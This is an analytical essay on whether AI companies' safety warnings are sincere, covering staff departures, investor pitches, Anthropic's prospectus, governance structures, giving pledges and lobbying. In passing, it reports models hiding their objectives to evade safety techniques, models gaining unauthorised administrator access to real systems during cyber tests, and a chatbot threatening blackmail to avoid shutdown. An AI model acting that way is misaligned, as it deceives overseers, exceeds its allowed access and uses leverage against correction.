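Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had helped to advertise the promise but could not get OpenAI to keep it, so a recruiter's sincerity does not guarantee that the company will do what he says it will. Leike did not say that the danger was invented. Goldman (2024) quotes his parting advice to colleagues to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing".

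OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other research groups. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible advantage in no longer separating safety researchers from other staff, but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Leike went to Anthropic and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, so OpenAI's failure to keep its promise helped two rivals that advertised their commitment to safety.

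OpenAI has since moved somewhat in the other direction. Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment work, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. But that April, a representative had replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the *New Yorker* asked to speak to the company's researchers on existential safety.

### Mission, shares or interesting work

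In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire researchers from its rivals, reportedly offering some of them $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported Amodei's claim that many of his employees had turned Meta down, and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Amodei refused to raise salaries to match, saying this would be unfair to other staff. Anthropic kept more of its staff than Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did at the time. But Safe Superintelligence, another company with a mission, lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta.

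The people who turned down $100 million also owned Anthropic shares, so their refusal is weaker evidence of devotion than it seems. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion at the time. At the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 it was worth about $1.76 trillion, almost 29 times as much, before it fell back towards $1 trillion. If we ignore dilution from new shares, an employee who held $5 million of stock in August 2025 had about $143 million at the end of that first day, and about $81 million at a valuation of $1 trillion.

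Nobody could have been sure of this in 2025, and anyone who stayed was taking a risk. But a researcher who worked there every day might well have expected the company to grow enormously. A refusal is therefore strong evidence of devotion only if the employee thought they were giving up money.

More recent evidence shows researchers moving to Anthropic, but their reasons are just as unclear. A quarter of the researchers who leave Google DeepMind now go to Anthropic, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026). This figure covers only people who left, so it doesn't show how likely a DeepMind researcher is to leave or how many go the other way.

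The best-known departures are hard to explain by safety concerns alone. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, within a week of each other. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shazeer chose OpenAI and Jumper chose Anthropic. Two more Gemini researchers soon left for Anthropic.

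*Business Insider* thought money was the simplest explanation for the departures from Google, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026). Google was already worth more than $4 trillion, so its shares had limited room to grow, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could offer stock before they went public. Shazeer had already made hundreds of millions of dollars after leaving Google once. He left in 2021 to co-found a start-up, and Google later paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back. The analysis also suggested that top researchers may prefer companies that work almost entirely on frontier AI. That would be a reason to join either OpenAI or Anthropic, whatever a researcher thought about AI catastrophe.

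In March 2026 Amodei credited Anthropic's mission for the company's success in keeping staff, according to AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits 'Mission' for Staff Retention*. He may be right, but the company's shares were also rising quickly and its researchers were working on some of the best models in the world. No published figures seem to compare people with similar pay, shares and work, so nobody can say how much the mission adds.

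The stock market listing may make employees' motives clearer. Once employees can sell their shares, those who are already rich have less financial reason to stay. If most of them stay anyway, the shares were probably not what kept them, though the reason could still be interest in the work rather than the company's purpose. If they leave, some may be going to spend their money on causes they care about, so leaving wouldn't show that they had worked only for the money. The most informative departures are by people who give up both the money and the work because they think the company has abandoned its purpose.

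### Anthropic's culture after 5,000 employees

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been at the company for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). On that estimate, about half the staff arrived when Anthropic was already rich and famous, so joining was no longer much of a gamble for the sake of a cause. The figure doesn't show that people leave quickly, because the median would also be nine months if nobody had ever left and half the staff had joined since February.

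Amodei works hard to pass on the founders' beliefs. He gives a talk to the whole company every two weeks, which staff call a "Dario Vision Quest", and writes long essays and memos. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the *Washington Post* found these had established "a constellation of beliefs" within the company. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that he had succeeded in making everyone feel "that we're sincere about the mission". Constant repetition might keep 5,000 people focused on safety when they would otherwise think only about sales, but it could also teach them to accept the company's reasons for whatever it does.

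Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in the summer of 2026, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company really does select for altruism and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But staff who believe that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that makes AI more capable, then wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

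Zarkesh adds that the same belief gives staff a reason to think badly of competitors. If OpenAI turned out to be nearly as careful as Anthropic, racing against it would be harder to justify, and people who had built their identity around doing good would have to ask whether their work was harmful. Jacob Coxon also told an interviewer that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. These are only two accounts, both from people who left and are likely to be more critical than those who stayed, but neither accuses their colleagues of pretending. If they are right, sincere concern can make a company less willing to slow down, which is close to what critics mean by a moral licence.

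Mowshowitz, who has never worked there, calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

Until 2024, OpenAI required people who left to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the ban existed. Kahn reports that anyone who broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned, and that OpenAI told staff they would also forfeit their shares if they refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022, quit in April 2024 and would not sign. He told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

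After Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would change the paperwork. Kokotajlo's sincerity is better judged by what he expected to lose than by what he actually lost. He put his shares at risk to keep the right to speak, which is good evidence that he believed what he had to say, but weaker evidence that his judgement of OpenAI's leaders was correct.

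Coxon trained models at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, forfeiting shares that would have started to vest two months later. In his posts he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised it as harshly as Anthropic.

Coxon's allegations were less specific than his posts might suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Leike described a shortage of computing power that he had experienced himself, and other people confirmed it. Coxon's resignation is better evidence about his beliefs than about any particular failure at Anthropic.

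People who resign may also gain something, most obviously attention. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts were viewed 169 million times within five days, and in November Coxon spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. An ambitious person might well give up some unvested shares for that much attention.

But he could not have expected it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", about a million people saw his warning. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had by then turned against data centres, and stresses that a large audience does not make a claim more credible. Coxon's timing was also odd if he was calculating. By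 early November he would have owned his shares, and he could have made the same accusation just before the company went public on 19 November.

Others suspected the company of benefiting from such warnings. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions sceptics who dismiss them as hype. When Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, some readers took this as fear marketing before the share sale. That interpretation is doubtful, because a company that wanted to look powerful and responsible would be unlikely to announce that it could not control its future products.

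paddo quotes Amodei as replying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". He could hardly have said otherwise without contradicting his own warnings, but he also published a plan to keep building. So the two men seem to have disagreed mainly about whether to continue, and much less about the danger.

### What staff can see, and what they can say

Employees know which requests for computing power are refused, how long a launch waits for a safety test and what reasons executives give each other, while outsiders can only guess. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI would have known that the Superalignment team was not getting its chips. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares or both.

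Restrictions like these can hide a lot without anyone lying, which makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose 25 people know about a broken promise, and each independently has a 10% chance of speaking out. The chance that nobody speaks is about 7%, so an outsider who hears nothing can be fairly reassured. If fear of losing their shares cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance that nobody speaks rises to about 78%, and silence is very weak evidence that no promise was broken. These numbers are only illustrative, because in reality people encourage each other to speak.

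Owning shares discourages staff from criticizing their company even where no contract forbids it, because a public scandal could lower the shares' value. Staff whose shares have not yet vested must also keep their jobs to receive them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements more subtly influence what people choose to write about. Vendrov says he chose emotional moments for his memoir partly because describing them would not violate the spirit of the agreements he had signed. Readers therefore learn how it felt to work at Anthropic, but less about the decisions that would show how the company weighed safety against speed. He also warns that Anthropic has many secrets and separate teams, and that he saw little of the company as a junior employee.

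Some current employees do speak openly. Two of Hubinger's colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon while working at Anthropic, and Benton called his account "broadly accurate". In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. These examples suggest that staff can talk about the danger quite safely, though signing the letter was hardly defiance, since Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it too. An employee who publicly criticised a particular launch and kept their job would be better evidence that staff can speak freely.

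Zarkesh points to a limit that changing the contracts would not remove. The former employee had begun to question Anthropic's effect on the world while working there, but recognised the extent of their motivated reasoning only after leaving and talking to people at other companies. Outsiders may find it easier to judge whether a company's reasons for what it does are good, even though insiders know more about what it does.

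## What investors and donors were told

Donors and investors mostly have to rely on what founders tell them when asking for money, whereas staff can compare a company's claims with what they see at work. Founders of AI companies have asked both groups for money, though a donor who fears AI wants the danger reduced and a commercial investor wants a profit. A founder who describes the future the same way to both is easier to believe than one who changes the story to suit the audience.

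### Gifts to OpenAI

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its backers had committed $1 billion, and that as a nonprofit it would not need to make money for anyone. It later said it had received only about $130 million in donations.

Open Philanthropy gave $30 million of this in a 2017 grant spread over three years. It said at the time that it expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the research the money would fund. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board, so the grant had in effect paid for influence over an organisation that might create the danger Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce.

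Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. People that close had probably discussed the danger many times when they had nothing to gain by exaggerating it, so they probably meant what they said about it. But these ties also made it hard for Karnofsky to act as an independent check on OpenAI. He left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife co-founded Anthropic.

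By 2019 OpenAI had decided that donations would never pay for enough computing power, so it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. It advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned them that its mission came before their profits. But it also offered the first investors up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could get back $1 billion. Few investments return more than that, so the cap would hardly have put off a person who cared only about money, and OpenAI gave up little by setting it.

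### Anthropic's first backers

Anthropic's first investors resembled donors. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* counts both among the AI safety movement's most influential donors. They knew the subject and had reason to look hard at the founders' claims, so their support is some evidence that the founders were sincere in 2021. Tallinn still had doubts, telling the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that this was also proliferation.

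Most of Anthropic's next round, $580 million in April 2022, came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then one of effective altruism's largest donors. FTX collapsed seven months later, and a jury convicted him of defrauding its customers. FTX's bankruptcy administrators later sold its stake of roughly 8% to institutional buyers for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. There is no sign that Anthropic knew about the fraud, but the case is a reason not to treat an altruistic backer's approval as proof of good conduct.

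By the spring of 2023 Anthropic needed more money than such backers could supply. TechCrunch obtained a pitch to investors in which the company sought as much as $5 billion. It planned to build a model ten times as capable as any that existed, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over the following 18 months. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

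Only a month earlier, Anthropic had told the public that it avoided publishing some of its research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since a company could keep its methods secret and still try to win. But while the public heard mainly about restraint, investors heard about a race that somebody would win for good, and any who believed this would want Anthropic to go faster.

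Anthropic told both the public and investors that AI would soon transform the world, so the pitch is poor evidence that the founders privately thought AI was ordinary software. It presented this prediction to the public as a reason for care and to investors as a reason to invest now. So far, no company has pulled permanently ahead. Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

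### A promise of safety before any product

Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 its reported valuation was $32 billion, and it still had nothing to sell. Sutskever and his co-founders had promised that their business model would protect both safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Investors who accepted this were giving up early revenue, seemingly for the sake of safety.

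They may have been paying for Sutskever himself, though. One of the investors was Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had published a long essay in 2023 dismissing the idea that AI would decide to kill people. In July 2025 Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for her own start-up at a reported valuation of $12 billion. It also had no product yet, and it had made no comparable promise about superintelligence. Investors would evidently pay billions for famous researchers from OpenAI whether or not those researchers promised to put safety first. Sutskever's company was worth more than Murati's, but he is also the more celebrated scientist, so we can't tell how much of the difference his promise explains.

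The promise gave investors very little protection if he changed his mind, and the public even less. Until a company has built something it could sell, it has no launch to delay, so it gives up nothing by showing restraint.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic tells investors on the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose. That purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

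The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, an AI competitor, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). It also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well they are aligned. The damage from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

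Mowshowitz read the document closely and found it strikingly calm. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wanted a grand mission but also wanted to sound as normal as possible. If Anthropic had invented the fear to excite investors, we would expect extinction to be central to its pitch to its largest audience of investors ever. Mowshowitz's reading is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the hype charge. It is also a reason to doubt the company's candour, since investors got a milder account than Amodei gives elsewhere.

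Anthropic does use safety as a selling point. The founders' letter to shareholders describes Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization", and Ortutay notes that the company presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI and courts business customers by emphasising how careful it is. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because the company must balance their interests against humanity's. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Its public purpose did not deter investors, but nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company without one.

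The prospectus is most awkward for Anthropic on self-improving AI. The company warns that AI which contributes to its own development might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". But Mowshowitz concludes that self-improvement is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Constantin reports that one of the Center for AI Safety's main charges was that Anthropic warns about the technology while offering it to investors as an advantage.

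The charge is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is sincere. Both passages could come from someone who believes that somebody will build self-improving AI and that Anthropic would do it most safely, or from someone who only wants to win and has careful legal advice. What Anthropic would give up to avoid the danger is more informative. Mowshowitz finds that it offers to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but makes slowing down depend on the whole industry.

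### Why the warning is weak evidence of motive

The State of AI observes that the risk section of a prospectus exists to warn investors that they might lose money. It also protects the company. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement left out an important fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Courts are also more likely to dismiss a complaint about an optimistic forecast if specific warnings came with it. These warnings matter even more in a first sale of shares, because the separate law that shields the forecasts of already listed companies does not apply.

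Outsiders can't use the prospectus's warning about extinction to judge whether Anthropic is sincere, because a company in its position would print the warning either way. If a chief executive had often warned of extinction in public, the company's lawyers would insist on including the warning even if its managers thought the idea was nonsense. The State of AI also pointed out, before the filing appeared, that Hubinger, a senior employee, would publicly contradict a prospectus that played down the danger.

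Legal caution may not explain everything. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to make such extreme disclosures, and counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But Meta went public in 2012, when nobody there was predicting a global catastrophe. Anthropic's staff had made the company's fears so public that leaving them out would have been riskier for Anthropic than for other companies.

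The same threat of investor lawsuits gives a company little reason to invent incidents in its prospectus, so the prospectus is good evidence that the events it describes happened. In the prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

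Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for describing the dangers to shareholders at great length while saying little about the dangers to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Anthropic's warning that losing control of its models might "adversely affect our business" can sound callous, but a prospectus has to describe risks to the business. The warning is therefore poor evidence of either indifference or fear.

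### What public officials asked for

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about its governance, safety and pace of work, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Senator Elizabeth Warren sent questions the day after the filing. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, reports that she asked whether safety controls were keeping up with the models, how the IPO would affect the risks, and how much revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to the company.

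Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico then wrote to Amodei and the board. Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reports that they asked Anthropic to explain how it would manage the existential dangers it had warned about, including loss of control. They also asked for an end date for the founders' special voting rights and fuller disclosure of how the company's trust works. Finally, they asked it to commit to reporting publicly how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profits.

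The officials are Democrats, and Maryland's comptroller said she was protecting the pensions of teachers, firefighters and other public workers. Their last request would also help outsiders measure sincerity, though that was not the officials' aim. An observer who hears that Anthropic delayed a model can only guess what the delay cost. Published figures would let people compare delays and see whether a supposed sacrifice had cost almost nothing.

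### Anthropic's trust

How tightly a governance rule ties a company's hands depends on who can change it.

Anthropic's main example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot have a financial interest in the company. The trust owns one special share, which lets it elect a majority of the board. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, former Federal Reserve chairman, and the head of a national security think tank. Mowshowitz regards them as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can act mainly through the directors they choose.

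Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, has asked whether it really does, and his answer is "Kinda". Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority, but one of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break a tie. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat. Either they saw no urgency or they could not find anyone suitable, but trustees anxious to restrain the founders would probably have hurried.

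The trustees elect their own successors. Before the share sale, the company's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, but loops assumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Since the sale, by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, but ordinary investors can't. The trust therefore protects Anthropic's mission much better against ordinary investors than against the people who run the company. To overrule it, the founders would still have to persuade their staff, many of whom joined because of that mission but also own shares that would lose value in a long delay.

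### The founders' vote

The seven founders control another special share, with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share's votes split in the same proportion as those of public shareholders if most of the founders can't agree. The share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days. Public shareholders can't vote it away, because together they never hold more than 49.9% of the vote.

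Anthropic argues that its structure protects safety from short-term commercial pressure. It could, because the founders can accept a costly delay without fearing a shareholder revolt. But they can also ignore shareholders who want them to slow down. This protection from shareholders gives the founders more freedom to act on their motives, good or bad, without committing them to anything. Founders with no interest in safety also like share arrangements of this kind. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

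The founders' control does make their later decisions easier to interpret. If Anthropic drops a safeguard, they will find it hard to blame a shareholder vote, though they could still blame the company's bills. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, some of which it must pay no matter how little its customers buy. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so at that rate it would take about eleven years of sales to cover the commitments. Revenue is growing fast, but a company that owes its suppliers this much can't easily stop selling new models for a year. These contracts probably constrain Anthropic more than the trust does, and they push it to keep releasing models.

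### Giving the money away

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued their combined stock at about $99 billion before the offering. At the offering price, the pledged part alone was worth $112 billion.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges to give away money as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Any founder can therefore cancel or shrink their own pledge, and the only penalty would be the humiliation of breaking a public promise. That penalty makes the pledges worth something, but the founders would lose much less by breaking them than by keeping them. They also have not settled when they will give the money or who will get it, and they can't sell most of their shares for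 months.

If the founders keep their pledge, each one's stake of roughly $20 billion would shrink to about $4 billion. They would still have their controlling vote, which doesn't depend on how many shares they own, so even keeping the pledge in full would be poor evidence against the suspicion that they want power. It would be good evidence that they don't care only about money, but that doesn't show they fear AI. Zuckerberg, who has long dismissed such fears, joined his wife in 2015 in pledging 99% of their Facebook shares.

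Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a charitable fund that it owns. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. About half the staff have joined a scheme to donate shares, and the company matches their donations by up to three to one. The value of all these donations depends on the share price. An employee who plans to save lives with the money therefore has an unselfish reason to want the company to grow, which may make arguments for slowing down harder to accept.

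### OpenAI's nonprofit before and after 2025

OpenAI's history is a better test, because people have already tried to change its structure. Until October 2025, a nonprofit board controlled the company. The board owed its duty to the mission, and investors had no vote. It dismissed Altman in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The formal rules had not changed, but the board could not use them against people who could take the company's value elsewhere.

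Investors then made their funding conditional on a new corporate structure. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

Under the deal it completed in October, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It owns about 26% of the company, which is now a public benefit corporation, and can appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The deal removed the limits on investors' profits, so people who had once invested "in the spirit of a donation" could now keep whatever their shares earned. The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a promise that directors would consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety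 and security. A foundation committee can also stop a release.

Before the change, the nonprofit's board could rewrite the structure unless the attorneys general, who supervise charities, stopped it. The foundation's board still has most of that power, though it must notify the attorneys general of major changes. When the deal took effect, almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. The attorneys general were the only outsiders who could insist on conditions without owning shares or threatening to resign, a power they had because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so no official has the same power over it.

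### Others who raise money on the danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he predicted that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and warned that people might fail catastrophically to control what followed. He also started an investment fund of the same name. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% in the first half of the year.

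Aschenbrenner's essays were excellent advertising for his fund, whatever his reasons for writing them. He invested in the AI boom and would have lost money if his forecast of rapid progress was wrong, which is good evidence that he believed it. The investment is hardly evidence of his concern about catastrophe, because nobody can profit from betting that everyone will die. Such a fund does best if AI advances quickly and governments don't hold it back, so his investors profit from the speed he warned about. He may still be sincere, but he has the same conflict of interest as Amodei.

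AI safety nonprofits can't pay out profits, but their budgets and salaries depend on donors who fear AI catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over the past decade. Some of the money now goes to public outreach. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one video it paid another creator to make. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

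Exaggerating the danger of AI can attract more viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about one of his videos that had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The detail was apparently real, and Spartz may well believe that AI is deadly, but he picked that detail for the title because it would attract viewers, much as a company picks which test results to publicise.

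David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Critics like him usually claim that safety groups serve Anthropic by promoting rules that favour it. There is a connection, since Tallinn and Moskovitz have funded the safety movement and were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

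That temptation will soon grow. Canelakes cites an estimate that Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock to charity, which could bring another $53 billion from the company. Many of them care about AI safety, and safety nonprofits presumably hope for a share. A group that attacks Anthropic now risks losing a lot in donations. The Center for AI Safety did so the day before the shares began trading, which is fairly good evidence that its criticism was sincere, unless it expects the attack to bring in more from other donors. A safety group that doesn't criticize Anthropic may sincerely approve of it, but outsiders will find that harder to believe in the next few years.

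## Lobbying and proposed rules

Donors and investors who doubt a company's warnings can keep their money, but a law binds everyone, including the company's rivals. A developer may therefore gain far more by persuading a government to fear AI than by persuading recruits or shareholders. Economists have two well-known explanations of how companies profit from regulation, and neither requires anyone to lie.

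### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. A firm might want subsidies, fixed prices or curbs on substitutes, and Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep new competitors out. Industries tend to win because the gains go to a few firms while the costs are spread across the public. If a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to five firms, each firm gains $20 million and will hire lobbyists to support the rule, while each customer loses only $2 and hardly any will write a letter opposing it.

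Stigler checked his theory against the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight too far for trucks to compete.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in 1983 that regulation is most likely to last when two different groups want it. In his example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Politicians can repeat the Baptists' argument while taking the bootleggers' money, and the two groups don't need to meet.

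In Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", the Baptists are believable partly because they don't sell alcohol. An AI developer that warns of catastrophe and asks for rules makes the moral argument but also has a commercial interest. Marc Andreessen used the phrase in a 2023 essay on AI, where the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups. But a company could want a law for the reason it gives and also profit from it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule that matches one group's wishes is not by itself proof of regulatory capture.

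### What separates capture from concern

The condition under which a safety measure reveals a company's concern applies to laws as well. Here *C* is what a rule would cost its sponsor, *V* is the value that a worried sponsor puts on the added safety, and *G* is what the rule would bring in, including both business taken from weakened rivals and goodwill for having supported it. Support is evidence of concern only when

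*G* < *C* < *V* + *G*

The rule has to cost the sponsor more than it brings in, but not so much more that even a company worried about AI catastrophe would refuse to support it. Outsiders can't observe these amounts directly, but they can check four things relevant to them.

Outsiders can check whether a proposed rule exempts small firms, since an exemption reduces what the rule's sponsor gains by keeping competitors out. The reduction may be small, because the exempt firms are the ones that threaten the market leader least. Suppose compliance costs any company $50 million a year. That is 0.5% of revenue for a leader with sales of $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. If the rule exempts companies with sales below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing, but a challenger with sales of $600 million still pays over 8% of its revenue.

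Outsiders can also ask whether a proposed rule would restrict the company sponsoring it more than other companies. A company that already publishes its safety policy, for example, loses almost nothing when a law requires every company to publish one.

Outsiders can also look at whether the company supports the rule when it is about to become law. General calls for regulation don't commit a company to anything, and it can make them for years while finding fault with every bill.

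Finally, the changes a company requests in private, which earn it no goodwill, should match what it says in public.

A company that sincerely fears AI can still fail any of these tests, because it may think a particular bill is badly written. The table shows how the tests apply to the main cases.

| Case | Spares small firms? | Binds the sponsor hardest? | Support for an actual law | Requests for changes |
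|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: licensing, 2023 | Altman said it should | Unclear, as there was no bill | Altman later opposed prior approval | Privately asked the EU for lighter rules |
| OpenAI: SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | No, it would bind all the leaders | Opposed it | Asked publicly for federal rules instead |
| Anthropic: SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | No, it would bind all the leaders | Lukewarm, after amendments | Publicly asked for weaker enforcement |
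| Anthropic: SB 53, 2025 | Yes, from its main duties | No, it already did most of this | Yes, before it passed | No private ones known |
| Anthropic: RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes | No | Only once the governor had softened it | Criticised an early version publicly |
| Anthropic: chip export controls | Not relevant | No, Nvidia and Chinese firms lose most | Yes | No private ones known |
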